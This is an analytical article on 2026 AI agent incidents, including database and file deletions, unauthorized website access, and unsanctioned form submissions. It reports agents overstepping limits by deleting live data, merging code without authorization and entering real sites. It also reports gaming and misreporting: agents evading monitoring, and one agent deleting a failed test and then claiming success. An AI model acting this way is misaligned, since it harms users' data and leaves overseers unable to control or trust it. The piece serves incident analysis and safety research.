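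The software company PocketOS lost a live database to an AI agent in April 2026. An agent could cause a loss like that by mistaking the database for a copy. It could also know that the database was live but assume that having the password meant having permission to delete it. Or it could delete a test system without realizing that the live one used the same storage. To determine which happened, an investigator needs the agent's instructions and a record of what it saw before it ran the delete command.

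In September 2026, an agent deleted about 48,000 files through links between folders. A link is an entry in one folder that points to another folder elsewhere on the computer. If a scratch folder contains 200 temporary files and a link to a folder of family photographs, many deletion tools would remove the files and the link but leave the photographs alone. A tool that follows links would also delete the photographs.

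An agent in this position could correctly judge that the scratch folder is disposable and that it is allowed to delete it, and still destroy the photographs. Knowing more about what people value would not help unless the agent also checked where the link led. The tests of YoloFS, the staging file system, included similar traps. A user can also run the agent under an account that has no permission to change anything outside the scratch folder, so that the deletion would fail when it reached the photographs.

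### Internet access without stated limits

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, also had an incident with an AI agent in August 2026. It had meant the agent to have internet access but had not stated the limits of that access. In Anthropic's security exercises, by contrast, the instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

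This difference matters for prevention. Correcting the false statement in Anthropic's exercises would have removed one source of confusion about whether the systems were real. At the UK institute, the agent had every reason to expect the real internet, so further proof would have added little. The agent lacked information about what it was allowed to do there, which matters because an agent that treats access as permission will find few limits on the open internet.

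The cases sort roughly as follows.

| Case | Likeliest error | A precaution against it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5's database deletion | the agent mistook a live database for a test one | a clear label on the live database, and a separate password |
| UK institute's incident | the agent assumed a permission that nobody had spelled out | a written list of permitted sites and actions |
| Police tip | the agent thought nobody would read the form, or thought it was allowed to send it | human approval before a form goes to an outside organization |
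| Government forms | the agent mistook the real site for the practice one, or accepted it as a substitute | ending the run when the practice environment fails |
| 48,000 files | the command reached beyond the intended folder | an account that cannot change other folders |
| PocketOS database | the loss fits all three causes | backups that the agent cannot delete |

Some of these precautions work even if the agent is confused or reckless. For example, an agent without the live database's password can't empty it. The drawback is that the developer may sometimes want the agent to repair the live database and will then have to grant access.

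Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built a tool that blocked every case in the report in testing. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is little evidence of how well the tool would block new forms of the behaviour. A fairer test would use kinds of website that the tool's developers had not considered and also count the harmless submissions it blocked.

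### Why a list of incidents gives no failure rate

Six accidents in one year may sound like a lot or a little, depending on how often agents do similar work without trouble. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, nor the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. Even a complete count of published incidents would depend on four things:

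published incidents = runs × rate of incidents per run × share noticed × share published

Suppose one agent makes a million runs and causes an incident in 1 of every 100,000, or 10 in total. Its developer notices five and publishes them all. Another agent makes 10,000 runs and causes an incident in 1 of every 100, or 100 in total. Its developer notices ten and publishes one. The first agent has five times as many published incidents, although the second is a thousand times as likely to cause an incident in any run.

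The share of incidents that gets noticed depends on how thoroughly people look. Anthropic's review began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests, where models are supposed to have no internet access. The company then widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, looking first for equally severe incidents and then, after finding none, for milder ones. It is still reviewing a much larger set of lower-risk transcripts, its own internal use of Claude, and some of its training environments. It may well find more cases, but this wouldn't mean that the models had become worse.

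Developers also publish selectively. In May 2026, during a security test, Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a report by The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarizes. Developers also have little reason to report cases where an agent correctly recognized a live database and left it alone. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organization that studies AI systems, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. Cross reports that a White House task force has since demanded immediate disclosure of unauthorized agent behaviour. If companies comply, the number of published incidents could rise even while agents improve.

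A sample that includes uneventful sessions can show how often a problem occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions from a public collection and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. About 2% of the sessions, or roughly 170, contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about the same number contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In some of these sessions, agents merged changes into a project's main code without authorization. Sampling error on a 2% rate is only about 0.3 percentage points either way in a sample this large, so misclassified sessions and differences between these users and others matter more. Neither rate measures harmful side effects, but a researcher could count those in the same way.

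The police tip and the government forms also came from tests, and agents may behave differently in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

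Accidents in tests could therefore exaggerate how often the same models would misbehave in real use. But Hsu and Arnesen studied evaluations designed to measure safety decisions, and Haiku was making up tasks on webpages, so the gap between tests and real use may be different in its case.

### What an agent's apology is worth

After an accident, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did. An agent that has just deleted a database can read the angry message and the error log, and can easily write a fluent apology that fits both. The agent may name the right cause, but it might have written much the same apology if the cause had been different.

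Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that an agent mistook a live database for a test one and that it knew the database was live and carried on anyway. The agent writes that it thought it was working on a test copy. If an agent that had made an honest mistake would write this 90% of the time, and a reckless one 80% of the time, the probability of an honest mistake becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

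The apology changed the investigator's estimate by only 3 percentage points. It would be much stronger evidence if reckless agents rarely wrote such things, but Anthropic mistakenly relied on what Claude wrote about simulations, and that mistake gives little reason to assume they rarely do.

Agents can also misreport their actions, which are easier to check than their reasons. Zhang describes a session in which an agent had to convert a project's tests to a new format. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests. Anyone who read only the final message would have missed the deletion, but they could have found it in the record of changed files.

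What the agent wrote before the accident is somewhat better evidence than an apology, because it can't be a response to the damage. Replaying the run would provide even better evidence. Anthropic could return Haiku to the police page and add either a line stating that officers read every tip or a line forbidding it to submit forms to public authorities. If the line about officers was enough to stop Haiku, it had probably not understood what the form was for, but if only the prohibition stopped it, it had more likely treated the missing prohibition as permission.
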